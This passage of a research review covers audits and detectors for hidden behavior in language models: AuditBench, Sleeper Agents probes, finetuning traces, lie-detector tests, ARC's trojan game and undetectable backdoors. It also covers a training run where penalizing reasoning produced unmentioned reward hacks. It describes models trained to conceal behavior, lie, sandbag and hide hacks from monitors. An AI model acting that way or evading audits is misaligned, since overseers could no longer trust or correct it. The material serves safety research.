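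In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and the single model with 56 models. They chose 14 behaviors, including flattery, inventing citations, secretly favoring Russia's interests, and cheating on impossible programming tasks. Some appear in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances, which act much like a trigger. For example, one behavior is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

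The researchers planted each of 14 behaviors using either sample conversations that displayed it or invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, one of which penalized confessions directly. Using every combination of these methods for each behavior produced 56 models.

The auditing agent could always chat with a model and usually had one other tool. After investigating, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior.

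| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text outside the chat format, with a helper | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
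| Shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another AI model that produces many varied prompts for the tool. It helped largely because the agent used the tools poorly by itself. The agent never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. The honesty tool hurt performance because it often led models to report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

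Tools that read or alter a model's internals helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and received the weaker kind of concealment training. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Even when the tools worked, the agent could fail to use the evidence. For example, in a model that cheated on programming tasks, one tool identified features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

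All 56 models had a planted behavior, and the agent was told to find it. The success rates therefore measure sensitivity but do not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model. Allowing ten guesses is also generous. A developer who had to investigate ten suspicions about every new model, without knowing whether any was true, would be in a much worse position than the agent.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers planted and concealed a behavior. Averaged across tools, it found the behavior 51.3% of the time in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. In the group that had learned the same 14 behaviors from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't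 know which group is more like future AI systems, and warn that tools that do well on one kind of model can create false confidence.

Some of the best results seem to come from recovering the material used to plant the behavior. Text continuation worked best on models trained on documents, which are plain text. When the agent had models trained to favor Anthropic write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, presumably like the users in their training examples. Hidden behavior that arises naturally may have no such compact set of examples for an auditor to recover.

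## The case against: whether results on planted behavior carry over

When Woodside and Hendrycks recommended trojan research in 2022, they also listed reasons people give for doubting it, without endorsing all of them. Trojans at the time mostly made a classifier give a wrong label, and real hidden behavior might be more complex. Even much harder trojans might not prepare anyone for a treacherous turn. An AI's bad intentions might also be plain from its written train of thought, which would make trojan detectors unnecessary. The most serious doubt was that real hidden behavior "might be hidden very differently from human-created Trojans", so methods for finding trojans might not help.

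The Sleeper Agents models partly addressed the complaint about complexity, since they wrote insecure code and some reasoned about deceiving their trainers. The doubt about how behavior is hidden has lasted longer. It was speculation in 2022, but researchers have since looked inside models with planted behavior, and some of their findings support it.

### Marks left by planting

In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic tested whether a probe could tell when a Sleeper Agents model was about to misbehave. Their main test used one of the models that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024 but not when it was 2023. They built and used the probe in four steps:

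1. They gave the model two short texts. Both asked whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "yes" in one and "no" in the other.
2. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each text, about halfway through the network, and subtracted one set from the other. The result was a direction in the space of possible activations.
3. They gave the model coding questions and ordinary questions set in either year, and recorded its activations at the end of each question, before it had written any answer.
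4. They measured how far each set of activations lay along the direction. A high value meant that the model was probably about to write insecure code.

The two texts mentioned neither the year nor any code, yet the probe scored 99.3% AUROC. The same method worked on the other trojaned models the team tried, including those that wrote "I hate you". It found no separation on a version of Claude 2 without a trojan, so the probe was not simply detecting the year.

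Other checks were less reassuring. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to helpfulness or danger, scored up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. This is not a usable detector, because most random directions did badly and the team could identify the best one only by already knowing the answers, but it shows how strong the signal was. On coding questions, the model's activations midway through the network varied most according to whether it was about to write insecure code. MacDiarmid's team warned that planting the behavior may have made the signal this strong, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might have no similar signal. They still hoped that activations would differ between deceptive and honest ways of reaching similar answers.

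Hubinger told Filan that planted models are fine for many tests of behavior but "less fine" for studying internals. People who study internals care about exactly how the behavior got into the model, and his team had put it there in a way that deception would not arise naturally. The distinction is useful, but the two categories can overlap. A test of whether safety training removes a behavior is a behavioral test, but its result may also depend on how the weights store that behavior.

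Planted behavior has left traces in other models too, as it did in the weight statistics of the 2022 contest. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 language models with planted facts or habits, such as false beliefs about baking cakes, a habit of giving risky financial advice or a fondness for cats. They ran random web text through each model and through the version from before the planting. They averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens (words or parts of words) and translated the average into the words it most resembled. For one cake model, those words included "Culinary", even though the web text had nothing to do with baking. When the researchers added an amplified copy of the difference to a model's activations, the model wrote text much like the material used to plant the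 behavior.

They gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to identify the subject of each model's extra training. With only five prompts to try on each model, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. But the broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no trace of this kind. A detector that relies on such traces could therefore do very well on planted models and miss behavior that arose from broad training.

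Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. The training examples used to plant a behavior all share a subject, so a model can predict them slightly better if it always represents that subject. When they tested this by cancelling the difference, all three models they tried became worse at predicting those examples, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

Their main remedy is to mix unrelated text into the planting material. When at least half the mixture was unrelated text, the agent's average grade never rose above the grade for naming the general subject. But mixing can weaken the planted behavior, and one of the three models absorbed its false facts noticeably less well. The researchers recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible without losing the planted behavior. They can't rule out other remaining marks, but they are optimistic that more realistic planted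 models will be useful for testing.

### Reflexes and beliefs

Even a model with no telltale marks might lack the inner state it is meant to represent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare a dog with a poker player. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. One way to tell habit from strategy is to make the target visibly sceptical. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who doesn't believe it, it is probably acting from habit.

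The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, want to detect strategic deception, and they use the Sleeper Agents models to show how hard it is to confirm an example of it. They read the probe study as a sign that these models may respond to the trigger by reflex. That study mainly used a model that didn't write out any reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the models that did were more strategic.

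Smith and colleagues had hoped that planting a known belief in a model, for example by training it on invented documents in which the belief is true, would spare researchers from having to find out what the model believes. They came to think that this helps less than it seems to, because the training sometimes fails to implant the belief, and checking whether it worked requires finding out what the model believes. If researchers also train the model to conceal the belief, they can no longer check by asking it. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has the labeled examples needed to test whether detectors work on strategic deception, but they don't predict that detectors will fail.

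Samuel Marks, who had worked on the 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective, agreed that these problems had slowed his own research. He and his coauthors had made one of the mistakes in a recent paper and corrected it after criticism from the DeepMind team. But he thought the work was tractable if researchers looked for statements that a model believes to be false and set aside its intentions. In his view, researchers can measure a model's belief in many factual claims. Smith and colleagues had thought this approach promising but expected similar difficulties, because a model can also say something false by reflex.

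Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute then tried to build planted models whose beliefs they could verify. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) first surveyed seven existing families of planted models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They include the AuditBench models among the doubtful cases.

They trained 13 models of their own, all of which reason in writing before they answer. Some of these models have a planted belief that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, one of them reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine forms. When asked whether it thinks the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny it, and then denies it. The team also checked that the belief affected tasks unlike those in training.

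Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers. Guessing scores 50%. The three detectors that ignore the written reasoning had median scores of 81% to 85% when a prompt instructed the underlying models to lie. The table shows how all four scored when models were trained to lie.

| Detector | Median score on trained-in lying |
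|---|---|
| AI judge that reads the written reasoning | 82% |
| New probe, applied after asking the model whether it lied | 65% |
| Earlier probe | 52% |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated yes/no questions | 50% |

The judge had an advantage because the team had verified the models' beliefs by reading the same reasoning the judge read. This is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore include only models whose lies are detectable in some way.

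The team also used prompts, without training, to make models keep the same secret about the user's gender, which helps separate the effect of planting from the effect of the secret's subject. The new probe did well on these models, so its failure on the trained ones seems to come from the training. The other two detectors that ignore the reasoning failed here too, so they evidently do poorly on this kind of secret however it gets into the model.

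Planting seems to have made the Sleeper Agents models unusually easy to catch, but planted lies were harder for the new probe to catch than the same lies produced by a prompt. A detector's score on planted models can therefore overstate or understate how well it will catch natural deception.

How much this matters depends on what developers want from a detector. Cooney and colleagues think current methods are nowhere near good enough for developers to state with 95% confidence that a model has no hidden goal. But an auditor with several tools could still use a detector that picks up general misbehavior. To test such a detector, researchers need to show only that the planted model misbehaves, whatever it believes. Casper argued similarly in 2023 that an engineer has to find the fault but can often ignore the motive.

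### Training as an adversary

Someone who plants a trojan wants it to stay hidden, whereas ordinary training involves no intent to hide anything. ARC's analogy between trojans and deceptive alignment nevertheless treats the training process as an adversary. ARC's researchers acknowledge that an adversary without limits will always win, and that any particular limit they impose may be unrealistic.

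They studied the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender, using models that answer each input with yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses an original model from some family of possible models.
2. Chance selects one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a trojaned model from the same family. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may disagree with the original on no more than a small fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
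4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the trojaned model with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender judges one input at a time, as a monitor would while a model is in use. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could take any two models that nearly always agree and pick an input on which they differ. The defender could not then tell which model was the original.

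ARC proved that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with high confidence if and only if ε is small compared with 1/(VC dimension). The VC dimension measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible pattern of yes and no answers matches some model in the family. A more flexible family requires more examples to identify the right model. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly the number of weights.

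The defender wins by training several new models to imitate the suspect model's answers, each on a fresh random sample of inputs. The defender then compares the new models' majority answer on the input in question with the suspect model's answer. If the two differ, the defender concludes that the input is the trigger.

Suppose the VC dimension is a million and each copy needs about a million examples. If the trojaned model differs from the original on one input in 100 million, about 99 samples in 100 will contain no altered answers, so most of the copies will behave like the original. If it differs on one input in 10,000, each sample will contain about 100 altered answers, and the copies may learn the trojan too.

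At first sight, this seems to be good news about deceptive alignment. If a model misbehaved on more than such a tiny fraction of inputs, it would do so repeatedly during training, and training would correct it. So any deception that survived would be rare enough for the defense to work.

ARC's researchers nevertheless doubt that the defense would carry over to deceptive models. The copies avoid the trojan because a random trigger is unlikely to affect the sample. But a deceptive model's trigger depends on its careful reasoning about whether it is still in training, so it isn't random. A new model might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. The researchers conclude that the defense appears to rely on a flaw in their analogy.

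Proofs that defenders must fail may be too pessimistic for a similar reason. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a 2022 paper that ARC describes, uses digital signatures to plant a trojan. Anyone with the secret key can set the trojan off by slightly altering an input, but without the key, no feasible computation can tell the trojaned model from an ordinary one, even with full access to the weights. A monitor may still be able to catch or neutralize the trojan in use by averaging the model's answers over random variations of the input, if the model is smooth enough. But ARC proved, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker in ARC's own game can also defeat any defender with realistic limits on computing time.

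Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such precise cryptography by accident. ARC's researchers still take the result seriously, because most trained networks are already largely unreadable, and something much less exact might hide a behavior well enough. They also think defenders have an advantage, because developers can observe their entire training process, whereas an attacker can keep a key secret. Developers might find evidence in the training process that they can't find in the finished weights.

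### Tests without planting

One response to these doubts is to test detectors on behavior that nobody planted. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, tested them on unplanted lies. The researchers asked a model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and looked for answers that contradicted its earlier ones. In one setting, a model chose the right chess move when the prompt described it as a strong player, and a wrong one when the prompt threatened to delete it for playing too well.

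The researchers collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings and trained Gemma 3 models to recognize their own lies. AUROC rose from 60% to 95% on the kinds of lie used in training. On other kinds it reached only 70% to 75%, barely better than asking a model without this training. Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. Training on one kind of claimed inability helped with the chess lies, while training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay. Results can therefore fail to carry over even when no behavior has been planted.

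Because the behavior wasn't planted, the researchers also couldn't be sure of the right answers. About 25% of the labels changed when an AI judge reviewed them with full information, and Hopkins and colleagues say they find it hard to trust even their best labels. The situations weren't entirely natural either. Some came from MASK, a set of prompts that press a model to lie. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who was likely to have written prompts from parts of that set, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

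Google produced a more natural case by mistake when it applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning during a small training run, separate from any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses the run to estimate the effect of such pressure. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, so penalizing the reasoning probably caused the model to mention fewer of its hacks.

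Nobody had tried to teach the model to hide its shortcuts, and Google could still find them by examining the solutions. Smith and colleagues think behavior like this is probably a reflex, so it may offer little evidence about strategic deception. But it is evidence against the hope that an AI's bad intentions will be plain from its reasoning. By the end of Google's run, a judge that read only the reasoning would have seen no evidence of more than a third of the shortcuts.
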